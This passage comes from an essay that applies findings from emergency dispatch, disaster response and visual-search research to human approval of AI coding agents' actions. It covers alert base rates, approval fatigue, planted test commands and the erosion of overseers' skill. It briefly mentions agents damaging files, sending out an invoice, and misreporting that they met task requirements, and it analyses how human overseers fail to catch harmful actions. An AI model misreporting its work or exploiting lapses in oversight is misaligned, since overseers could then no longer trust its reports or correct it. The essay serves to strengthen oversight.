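The main result is fragile. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases rather than the planned 1,500 so that a doctoral thesis could include the trial, and they report that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies and found only these two randomised trials. They rated MADLAD at high risk of bias and had "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial. One flaw in MADLAD was that its groups were unequal in size. The group with visible scores was larger, possibly because dispatchers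 wanted the advice and repeated the comparison when the software hid the scores.

Nobody has tested why dispatchers followed the software so much more readily in Sweden than in Copenhagen, but differences between the two kinds of advice may explain it. The Swedish dispatchers had to send the ambulance to someone, and they asked for the score when choosing which patient to send it to, so following it took no extra effort or vehicles. A Copenhagen alert interrupted a call, and following it meant sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. The alerts were also usually wrong, whereas a ranking of patients can't raise a false alarm because one of them has to go first.

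A person answering an approval prompt has to decide anyway, as in Sweden, and has to look out for something rare, as in Copenhagen.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out real problems from everything else. The same arithmetic therefore applies to cardiac arrests and harmful actions. Let π be the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event is present. Let *s* be the sensitivity, the share of real events that trigger an alert, and *c* the specificity, the share of harmless cases that don't. Then the share of alerts that are true is

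*s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)).

The Copenhagen software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, which gives:

- True alerts: 1,110 × 0.85 ≈ 944
- False alerts: 167,939 × 0.026 ≈ 4,366

About 18% of the alerts were correct, which few people would guess from the accuracy figures. Calls without a cardiac arrest outnumbered calls with one by about 150 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produced most of the alerts.

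If an adviser with the same accuracy watched an AI agent, and one action in 1,000 was harmful, it would raise 85 true alerts and about 2,600 false ones per 100,000 actions, so only about 3% of its alerts would be true. For half the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the adviser could flag no more than about 0.085% of harmless actions, roughly a thirtieth of the Copenhagen rate. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code is closer to that rate. If it flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, about 17% of its alerts would be true at this base rate, almost exactly the same share as in Copenhagen.

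Designers often set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, a "fail-safe approach" described in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. This causes more false alarms, which can make operators respond more slowly or not at all. In a survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warnings of both high and low reliability, and it mentions simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same when the rate of false alarms changed.

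### When it is reasonable to ignore an alert

A dispatcher who sees an alert has also heard the call. Across both groups in the Copenhagen trial, the software flagged 54 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, and it raised 4,283 false alerts. When the software flagged an arrest and the dispatcher didn't suspect one, the dispatcher was right roughly 98 or 99 times out of 100. The exact figure is uncertain because dispatchers must also have wrongly suspected an arrest on some of the calls that triggered false alerts.

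Experience would also have taught dispatchers to trust their own judgement. The 54 arrests that they missed and the software caught amount to between three and four a month for the whole centre, while the software produced about nine false alerts a day. An individual dispatcher could easily go months without such a miss.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an overall increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which seems justified by the chance of saving a life. Dismissing an alert was right nearly every time, but the habit was probably still a mistake, because a missed arrest is much worse than a wasted journey.

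The rule for refusing an action, which weighs the probability of harm against how bad each of the two errors would be, gives the same result. If about one in 75 disputed alerts is true, the dispatcher should heed them whenever missing a cardiac arrest is more than about 75 times as bad as sending a needless response.

Under this rule, an overseer should sometimes obey even very unreliable alerts. If 3% of an adviser's alerts are true, refusing is right whenever an unsafe approval is more than about 30 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The engineer who rated losing the team's branches as 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should refuse every time the alert appears, even though about 97% of the alerts will be false. Heeding a false alert also does less harm than in Copenhagen, because a coding agent whose action is refused can usually find another way to continue.

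However, if an engineer refuses every action that triggers an alert, the software could simply block those actions itself. The engineer is useful only if they can tell true alerts from false ones, and for that they need something to check. In the Copenhagen protocol, which Amann and her co-authors describe, a dispatcher who sees an alert asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer takes seconds and bears directly on whether the alert is correct. A warning about the branches could similarly list the ones that contain unfinished work, rather than only saying "high risk", which gives the engineer nothing to check.

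### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, and most of the requests are presumably harmless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One practitioner worried about the requests at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar ones.

Repeated approval is therefore a poor sign of what people want, as the researchers warn, because users may click approve out of boredom as well as satisfaction. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more informative. Its testers are very unlikely to have started wanting dangerous commands, yet they refused far fewer of them late in a session than at the start. They may have grown tired or come to trust the agent, but either way they were no longer checking properly.

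People do ration their attention somewhat sensibly. In the same survey by Salerno's team, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This works for actions that look dangerous, but it wouldn't have helped in the invoice case, where the agent asked to send an ordinary-looking file to an approved recipient.

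*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Since these are all reports of damage, they can't show how often prompts prevent it.

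Screening out harmless actions makes each remaining request more likely to matter. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and software clears 90% of the harmless ones and passes everything else to a person. About one in 100 of the requests that person sees will be harmful. The same adviser, with the Copenhagen accuracy, would then be right in about 25% of its alerts instead of 3%. This assumes that the filter clears no harmful actions and that its mistakes are independent of the adviser's. Neither assumption is safe when the filter and the adviser are both language models, because such models often make the same mistakes.

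### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

If people neglect what they can't easily check, a better display of the agent's work should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea, using an agent that carries out tasks on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

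The participants in the first study ran the agent themselves, using its normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed.

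For the next study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of finished work. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks, but the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as reading the wrong price off a page.

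The last study compared the normal display with a new one that added the requirements and assumptions and linked them to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four finished answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
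| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, and even this overstates the new display's benefit. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. With so few participants, the apparent gain in speed could also be chance. The rise in confidence is the most worrying result because it was largest among people who had just missed an error, and people who feel sure have little reason to check again.

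The new display relied partly on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement, and the researchers suspect that the ticks made people more confident. The consent ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested avoids this problem by taking its facts from an independent record. People using it approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as people with a conventional prompt.

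*Trusting the Tool* summarises two findings about how to reduce over-reliance on AI. Explanations help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, and it also helps to ask people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. An approval prompt could combine the two by first asking the engineer which branches to delete, then showing which ones the command would delete. Engineers would find this tiresome for every command, but bearable if it were used only for the few that nobody can undo.

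### Taking the bad options away

All these designs leave people free to ignore the advice. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) restricted that freedom in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, trying to save as many tiles as possible. An AI model scores the burning tiles, and the game fades out the low-scoring ones so that the player can't choose them.

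Let *q*(*a*) be the AI's score for action *a*, rescaled so that the best available action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Leaving aside a small random adjustment, the player may choose any action for which

*q*(*a*) ≥ 1 − ε.

The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much freedom the player has. If four burning tiles score 1, 0.94, 0.6 and 0, setting ε to 0.1 lets the player choose between the top two. At ε = 0 only the tile the AI scores highest remains, so the AI effectively makes every choice. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile.

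Players did best with ε at about 0.1, losing about 30% fewer tiles than people with a free choice and 2.3% fewer than the AI alone. Since the AI alone was much better at the game than people alone, most of the 30% came from preventing people's worse moves. Human judgement added the 2.3% improvement over the AI, which is small but statistically significant, and players achieved it without having to work out when to trust the AI.

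This avoids the Copenhagen problem, because users can't neglect the advice once the system has removed the other options. But it takes away some of the control that designers of emergency systems have always wanted users to keep. If the AI fades out the right tile by mistake, the player can't save it. Straitouri's team calls the task a toy game. Unlike many real decisions, it has a score that completely defines success, and the researchers could play 400 games at each setting to find the best ε.

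### Narrowing a yes or no

The method breaks down for an overseer, who has only two options. Rescaling always gives one of them a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Almost any ε below 1 then leaves only the AI's answer, so the system would decide every case. Setting ε to 1 leaves both options, so the system would decide none.

A designer could compare the scores without rescaling them, so that the software decides a case when one answer scores much higher than the other and leaves it to the person when the scores are close. Amazon's Kiro already uses this arrangement, which is no longer narrowing in the sense used in the game.

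MADLAD provides some evidence for this arrangement. Spangler and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software's choice had stood when its confidence was high and the dispatcher's choice had stood otherwise. The ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient first in 71.8% of cases, nearly as often as if the software had always been followed, and more often than the 68.3% that dispatchers achieved when free to override any score. The arrangement works because the Swedish software was wrong more often when its confidence was low. It would not catch misreadings of consent made with high confidence, like those of Anthropic's check.

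Another approach is to give the overseer more than two options. Four participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said that when the agent sought approval, they wanted to be able to propose an alternative as well as accept or reject. For the branches, the prompt might offer to delete only the private copies, archive the shared ones, delete everything as proposed, or do nothing. An advisory tool could then fade out any option the team couldn't reverse, and the engineer would choose among the rest based on what was intended.

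Nobody has yet tested such a menu on approvals, and writing one is harder than in the game, where the rules determined which tiles a player could choose. If the agent writes the options, they may all contain the same misreading of the task, and narrowing them would only help the engineer choose the least bad of several wrong actions. "Do nothing" would therefore have to stay on the list, whatever score the adviser gave it.

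## Expertise, regular use and practice

An overseer can tell that every option on a menu is wrong only if they know something its writer didn't. Emergency managers got such knowledge from experience with both their software and emergencies. People who oversee AI agents get plenty of experience with approval prompts but may see very few harmful actions.

### EMISARI, a system with almost no content

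Murray Turoff designed EMISARI for the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, and later set out the agency's beliefs about emergencies in *Past and Future Emergency Response Information Systems*. The first was that a system people don't use regularly beforehand "will never be of use in an actual emergency". People in a crisis work 14 to 18 hours a day and have no patience for anything unrelated to it. Almost everything that happens is an exception to the plan. Nobody can predict who will do what, because the person who steps into a role may not be the one the planners had in mind.

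A designer who accepts these premises can't build in the right information for the next crisis, so EMISARI gave its users ways to communicate and let them supply the content. It began as a computerised Delphi system, in which experts pool their opinions without meeting. When the agency had to administer a national freeze on wages and prices in 1971, its staff converted the system in one week. The design wasn't specific to wages or prices, so officials later used it for coal strikes, chlorine shortages and natural disasters, with 200 to 300 users around the country. Routledge, one of Turoff's publishers, says this use continued until the mid-1980s. IDA, by contrast, could plan without an expert, but only for the port in its database.

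A "monitor", who knew the subject but didn't need technical skills, set up EMISARI's structure and could change it at any time. During a gas shortage, the monitor might create an entry for each region's reserves and assign someone to report the figure. Turoff's specification, which slightly extends the original system, also includes decision templates. Each one lists the states a case can be in, the choices available in each state (including "other"), who may choose, and what happens next. The software records what users search for and don't find, so that somebody can supply it. Users can attach a discussion to any piece of data, which brings together people who may not have known they shared a problem.

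The evidence for these premises is one agency's experience, and EMISARI's history counts against the first premise. EMISARI went from prototype to national service in a week, so its users can't have had much practice with it. But a wage freeze gives people far longer to learn a system than a fire does, so the premise may still hold for faster emergencies.

*The Design of a Dynamic Emergency Response Management Information System (DERMIS)* (Turoff, Chumer and colleagues, 2004) turned this experience into a general design. It combined nine premises from EMISARI with five concepts from published research, and derived eight design principles and three supporting considerations. *IS Capability for Incident Management and the DERMIS Design Premises* (Van Den Eede, Muhren and colleagues, 2006) summarises the nine premises, several of which add detail to the older beliefs. The system should filter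 information but let users reach whatever it has filtered out, and it should log events without giving anyone extra work. It should also describe each role's tasks and information needs well enough for someone else to take over when a person becomes exhausted.

### Practice at saying yes

Overseers of AI agents already meet the first premise, since some of them answer hundreds of prompts in a session. But regular use helped emergency staff because their everyday and crisis tasks were alike. Someone who had used the system to report a routine shortage already knew how to report a serious one. An engineer who has approved 5,000 harmless commands has practised only reading and approving prompts. When a command is harmful, the engineer has to refuse it, find out what the agent has already done and perhaps repair the damage, none of which the approvals provide practice in.

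The premise about exceptions doesn't carry over directly either. EMISARI's users knew they were in a crisis, whereas most of an agent's actions are routine and the exceptions look like the rest. But it is hard to predict what the exception will be in both settings, which is a good reason to copy the "other" in Turoff's templates, so that users can answer "ask Maria, it's her branch" instead of only yes or no.

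In the branch case, the missing fact was that a colleague planned to finish one of the branches next week. The colleague knows this, so no model needs to guess it. An approval aid built like EMISARI would notify whoever last worked on each branch and attach their replies to the request. Doing this for every command would be absurd, but it takes little effort for a deletion that can wait an hour.

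Turoff later developed the idea of letting people judge only what they know about. *Dynamic Emergency Response Management for Large Scale Decision Making in Extreme Events* (Turoff, White and colleagues, 2008) describes a voting method in which experts compare options and can change their votes at any time. They can also answer "no judgment", or "no judgment at this time" if they expect to vote later. A second scale shows how much those outstanding votes could still change the result. People overseeing an AI can't give either answer, so someone who doesn't understand a request has to guess or refuse.

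Handing over the role is harder for overseers than for emergency staff. A replacement logistics officer can read a description of the job, but a colleague who takes over the engineer's prompts doesn't know what the engineer meant by "old branches". The handover would need to include the task's purpose, in the engineer's own words, and any limits on it.

### Calculations that the user can check

Rasmussen, Pedersen and Grønberg (1986), of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave a different answer to the problem of expertise. For *Evaluation of the use of Advanced Information Technology (Expert Systems)*, they reviewed decision support for industrial emergencies, studied ten Danish accidents and interviewed experienced fire officers. They noted that senior managers don't follow the step-by-step methods of decision theory, and that software built on those methods had not been very successful.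 They still saw a role for computers in analysis, but would give them "only well defined analysis tasks", and only in support of people who can judge the data and whether the method's preconditions hold.

They recommended that designers identify those tasks by studying what each person in an emergency has to decide, what information each decision requires and who holds it, before choosing the software. Their review borrows a scheme with four levels of decision, from long-range planning to day-to-day operations. Algorithms can find the best answer at the operational level, where problems are deterministic, but the higher levels need other tools.

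EMISARI was designed on the assumption that the content of a crisis is unpredictable, while the Risø approach depends on parts of it being predictable enough to calculate. Both can be true of the same emergency. Nobody could have predicted the Fukushima accident in detail, but calculating how a plume would spread in a given wind was still a well-defined problem.

Working out which branches match a pattern is a very well-defined analysis, but the result is reliable only if the list of branches is current, and the software may be reading a copy of the server's list that is several days old. An experienced engineer would know to ask about this. The people without software backgrounds whom Yan studied probably would not, and neither would an engineer working with an unfamiliar tool. The second half of the Risø rule therefore fails for many overseers, and an approval aid for them has to check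 such preconditions itself and show the result, for example by stating when it last refreshed the list.

### How fire commanders choose

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how experts decide when they have little time. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer described the whole incident before answering questions. The researchers then identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently, and asked how the officer had chosen.

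Klein and colleagues expected fire commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them. In most cases, the commanders had considered only one. They recognized the fire as a familiar type, and the usual response came to mind. Klein's team called this a recognition-primed decision.

| How the officer decided | Oil pumping station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation or a past case | 10 | 117 |
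| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |

Commanders also use recognition to predict what should happen next. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was also very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers' explanation is that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

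Commanders imagine carrying out the first response, and if it doesn't fit, they reject it and try the next. A commander rescuing a woman who hung from a sign support on a highway overpass went through four ideas this way in under a minute, and chose a belt that firefighters use on ladders. She slipped through it, and a crew below caught her. He realised afterwards that a simple rope would have been better, but he hadn't thought of it.

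At the pumping station, commanders could not rely on recognition because none of the local chiefs had seen a fire on that scale. One said that "our heads were like stone". They argued over options for two days, spent a third day planning, and then brought in consultants who knew such fires and quickly saw what to do. The fire took a week to contain.

The officers were recalling events, some more than five years old, and the researchers often had to suggest the alternatives that made something a decision point. The researchers didn't formally check whether different coders would classify a decision in the same way, and they weren't trying to find out whether the decisions were correct. However, the interviewers looked first for signs of comparison, and the officers insisted that they hadn't compared anything, which supports the main finding. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive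 Expertise*, report that later researchers found the same pattern in military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would ignore software that offers options, or do worse with it, while software that improves their understanding of the situation would help. The overpass rescue suggests an exception, because a list with "rope" on it could have helped that commander. The Swedish dispatchers are another, since they usually sent the ambulance to the patient the software ranked first. But a dispatcher comparing two patients by phone has much less to recognise than a commander looking at a fire.

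The most useful idea for approval aids may be to show the expected result of an action before it runs. Before a deletion, the aid could show that four branches should be removed, and the system could stop if the pattern suddenly matched 40. The engineer would then get the kind of warning that the officer in the burning house got from the silence, without needing 23 years of experience.

### Nuclear exercises

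Nuclear emergency managers are in the same position as the pumping-station chiefs, because hardly any of them have handled a major release, so they have to rely on exercises. *Decision support systems and emergency response exercises* (2009) describes two exercises in which a Romanian team used RODOS and a second system, MOIRA. One was a 2005 international alert exercise about a reactor at Cernavoda in Romania, and the other was a national drill about a release from Kozloduy, across the border in Bulgaria.

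Some of the most useful results from exercises concern people more than software. The groups in the RODOS project's workshops, for instance, felt little need for help with ranking. House-fire commanders would probably have said the same, but they had seen hundreds of house fires. The workshop groups had no such experience with accidents, so their confidence that they could do without comparison is harder to justify. The British advisers who saw four scenarios and fixed on one may have had the same problem.

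### When experience teaches

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement and Klein much of his studying its successes, but in a joint paper they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The setting must be regular enough to contain patterns, and the person must have had a chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning requires immediate and accurate feedback. Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt certain of his assessments of officer candidates even after statistics showed that they had almost no predictive value.

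Overseers meet the first condition in part. A given delete command does the same thing every time, but an agent's behavior may change whenever its developer releases a new model. Overseers fall further short on feedback. The harm from a bad approval may not appear for weeks, and a refused action never runs, so the overseer doesn't find out whether it would have done damage. Harmful cases are also rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an engineer who answers 100 prompts a day gets one about every ten working days, and may not notice it.

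Researchers have sometimes been able to teach people what would otherwise take years of experience to learn. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used these findings to build a training programme for new nurses. AI companies could do something similar with their incident logs, because no single overseer has seen many agents go wrong, while Anthropic alone has collected dozens of cases.

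### Why people miss rare targets

Even an overseer who knows what harm looks like may miss it because it is rare. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people say whether a target, such as a gun in an X-ray of a bag, is present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

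They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell targets from other things (*d*′) from their readiness to answer "present" (the criterion, *c*). Applied to approvals, let *H* be the share of harmful actions the overseer refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

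where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 90% at 1.28. Caruso and colleagues found a large shift in *c* when targets were rare, and no significant change in *d*′. People could still see the difference but needed more convincing. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some studies with weaker results went unpublished, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. The analysis also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

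A shift like this can be sensible. Take an overseer who refuses 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, which gives *d*′ = 2.56 and *c* = 0. If a share π of actions is harmful, an unsafe approval costs *U* and a wrongful refusal costs *W*, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c* = (1/*d*′) ln[ ((1 − π)/π) × (*W*/*U*) ].

With one harmful action in 1,000 and *U* equal to 99 times *W*, the best *c* is about 0.9. The overseer then refuses only 65% of harmful actions, but wrongly refuses just 1.5% of harmless ones. If a wrongful refusal counts as 1 and a wrongful approval as 99, errors total about 49 per 1,000 actions, compared with 110 at the original setting and 99 if the overseer approves everything. An overseer who stays equally alert to both kinds of error would therefore do worse than one who approves everything.

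If an unsafe approval were 1,000 times as bad, the best *c* would be almost exactly 0, and drifting to 0.9 would be a serious mistake. Telling overseers to be more suspicious therefore makes sense for the worst actions but wastes effort on the rest. For those, the aid has to improve *d*′ by giving overseers better evidence.

Feedback can make the shift worse. In the combined data, people became more reluctant to answer "present" when they learned after every search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because nearly every message confirms that there was no target. Overseers may get similar feedback when they approve an action, nothing bad happens, and the next prompt appears.

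### Planting tests

Airports partly address this problem with software, required in many countries, that projects fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. When a screener detects one, a message immediately appears saying it was a test. Screeners who miss too many have to retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

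Students searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, planting extra targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the 32 participants looked at about as many shapes as before, but looked first at those resembling the target they had seen planted most often. This fits another of the experiments, in which all the planted targets were of one type and only detection of that type improved.

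So if a company's planted cases were all file deletions, its overseers might get better at catching deletions but no better at catching a leaked invoice. The planted cases would have to cover every kind of harm that matters, and the company would again face the problem of listing those harms in advance.

Planted prompts would also have to be frequent. In the experiment that raised detection to 75.6%, a quarter of all searches were planted. If one real action in 1,000 is harmful, raising the share of harmful prompts to 10% would take about one planted prompt for every nine real ones. Few engineers would accept that on top of hundreds of real requests, though it is more practical where software has already removed most of the prompts.

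Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A harmful command is also harder to plant than a letter in a visual search task, because it has to look like part of the agent's work and do nothing if the overseer approves it.

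Planted tests may be more valuable as measurements. Anthropic's planted command, for example, exposed a lack of checking that no approval rate could have revealed. Such tests work better for teams than for individuals, because someone who catches five of ten planted commands could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

### Losing the skill to oversee

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities required for oversight. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is least prepared for the rare failure that the machine can't handle. Fire commanders avoided this because they kept fighting fires. An engineer whose agent writes all the code may gradually lose the knowledge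 needed to judge a strange command, and a beginner may never acquire it.

The argument is plausible, but its evidence comes mostly from other uses of AI. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from missing a dangerous deletion. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

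Their proposals include planted errors, regular practice without AI, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. They report no tests of these proposals, and they acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. Still, practice without AI makes sense if recognition depends on remembered cases. For example, an engineer who sometimes cleans up branches by hand will remember which ones are easy to delete by mistake.

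Whether people want to do the job also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three experts to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure borderline answers got a fair grade. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers.

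Faas and colleagues draw on four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue weakens), and the intention to do the job well. Regularly using a prompt guarantees none of these, except perhaps a little knowledge. The participants' preferences also make sense as a way to use expertise, because someone who knows that a grader scores vague answers too highly can search for those answers.

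Organisations may be slow to invest in any of this. Van Den Eede and colleagues built a simulation model around the "capability trap", in which managers push people to work harder because that brings results at once, while investment in skills takes much longer to bring results. An engineer who spends an afternoon cleaning up branches by hand delays this week's work, and the benefit may be one command that they refuse to approve next year.

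## Time pressure

An engineer who never finds an afternoon to clean up branches by hand will probably say there was no time. Overseers also pay less attention to approvals when other work takes up their time. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affected how closely practitioners checked their agents, as did trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. A port manager with a burning tanker is short of time because the emergency demands a quick decision, so a tool that relieves one kind of shortage may not help with the other.

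Time pressure has at least five parts: where the deadline comes from, how long it is, how many decisions one person faces, what happens if nobody decides in time (the default outcome), and whether anyone can undo the action.

| | Tsunami warning in Indonesia | Hurricane evacuation in Louisiana | AI agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the deadline | The wave | The storm, and how fast the roads can empty a city | Usually the user or an employer |
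| Length | 3 minutes to the first warning | Up to 72 hours before landfall | No fixed limit |
| Number of decisions | One per strong earthquake, then updates | One every six hours, as forecasts change | Sometimes hundreds per session |
| Default outcome | People stay on the coast | People stay at home | The action doesn't run |
| Undoing it | The centre can cancel a false alarm but can't give back lost minutes | Residents can drive home again, at a cost | Depends on the action |

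The most important difference is what happens if no one acts. Waiting is a choice that can kill people when the warning centre does nothing, because they stay in the path of the wave, whereas the branches stay where they are if the engineer does nothing.

### Three minutes to warn a coast

Most of Indonesia's tsunamis start at a fault zone very close to its shores. *Decision Support Interface for Tsunami Early Warning in Indonesia*, by Friedemann, Raape and colleagues, describes the decision support system that German and Indonesian institutes built for the warning centre in Jakarta. The paper puts the total time available for detection, warning and evacuation at 20 to 40 minutes, so any time the system's operator spends thinking leaves people less time to reach high ground.

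The centre belongs to BMKG, the national agency for meteorology and geophysics. According to BMKG's *Strengthening Tsunami Early Warning in Indonesia Through Offshore Observations and EEWS Integration* (2025), processing an earthquake took one or two days before 1990, three hours until 2007 and five minutes from 2008. The timetable now calls for a first warning within 3 minutes, an update within 10, a comparison with sea-level gauges after 30 to 60, and an end to the warning within 120. Actual performance may be somewhat slower. *Assessment of Hypocenter Accuration and Dissemination Performance* (Riama, Hakim and colleagues, 2025) found that from 2020 to 2024 the agency generally had reliable earthquake data in under three minutes and sent its warnings in under ten, though most of that period came before the three-minute timetable.

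The centre saves time by doing most of the calculation beforehand. Its software compares the earthquake's position, depth and magnitude with a library of about 22,000 simulated tsunamis and retrieves those that fit. The first warning therefore usually goes out before any instrument has detected a wave. *Development of Indonesia Tsunami Early Warning System* notes that reducing uncertainty always takes time. During the 2022 Cianjur earthquake, for example, a separate system that warns of shaking had an estimate after 6 seconds, with large errors. The estimated position settled after 7.5 seconds and the magnitude after 12, but the magnitude was still wrong by 0.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 16 in energy.

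The operator's screen shows this trade-off as a timeline. A thick red line marks the present, blue lines mark the deadlines, and a shaded band between them shows how much time remains. The timeline also shows when the wave, if there is one, should reach the next buoy or tide gauge, so the operator can decide whether to wait for that reading or warn people now. Friedemann and colleagues expect the operator to still be uncertain when the deadline arrives, so the screen has to support a decision on incomplete evidence.

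BMKG has also decided in advance how high a wave justifies evacuation, so the operator doesn't have to work that out during an emergency. A forecast wave above 3 metres calls for complete evacuation, one between 0.5 and 3 metres calls for evacuation, and a smaller one calls for keeping people away from beaches and riverbanks.

Even a three-minute response can be too slow. In the 2018 Palu disaster, the tsunami struck within two to three minutes, according to The ASEAN Magazine's *Indonesia's Early Warning System*, too soon for a message from Jakarta to do much good. If a hazard moves faster than the people meant to approve the response, the decision has to pass to someone closer, such as residents who head uphill when they feel the ground shake.

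### An evacuation that needs three days

Forecasters can track a hurricane for days, but evacuating a large city also takes days. The US tool for planning these evacuations, HURREVAC, combines forecasts of when dangerous winds will arrive with estimates of how long each area takes to clear. Emergency managers use the result to build a timeline for their decisions, as FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024) explains. *HURREVAC*, a page in the federal U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit, warns users that the software "cannot make the evacuation decision for you".

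Hurricane Ida showed how little of such a timeline may be usable. The City of New Orleans' *After-Action Report / Improvement Plan* (2022) records the first advisory at 10 a.m. on 26 August 2021 and landfall just before noon on 29 August, about 74 hours later. Louisiana can reverse inbound highway lanes so that every lane leads out of the region, but KFF Health News' *20 Years After Katrina, Louisiana Still Struggles With Evacuation Plans* reports that several triggers must be met at least 72 hours before landfall. On those figures, officials had about two hours after the first advisory to commit the state to a mass evacuation. Early forecasts suggested a category 2 storm, but Ida arrived as a category 4.

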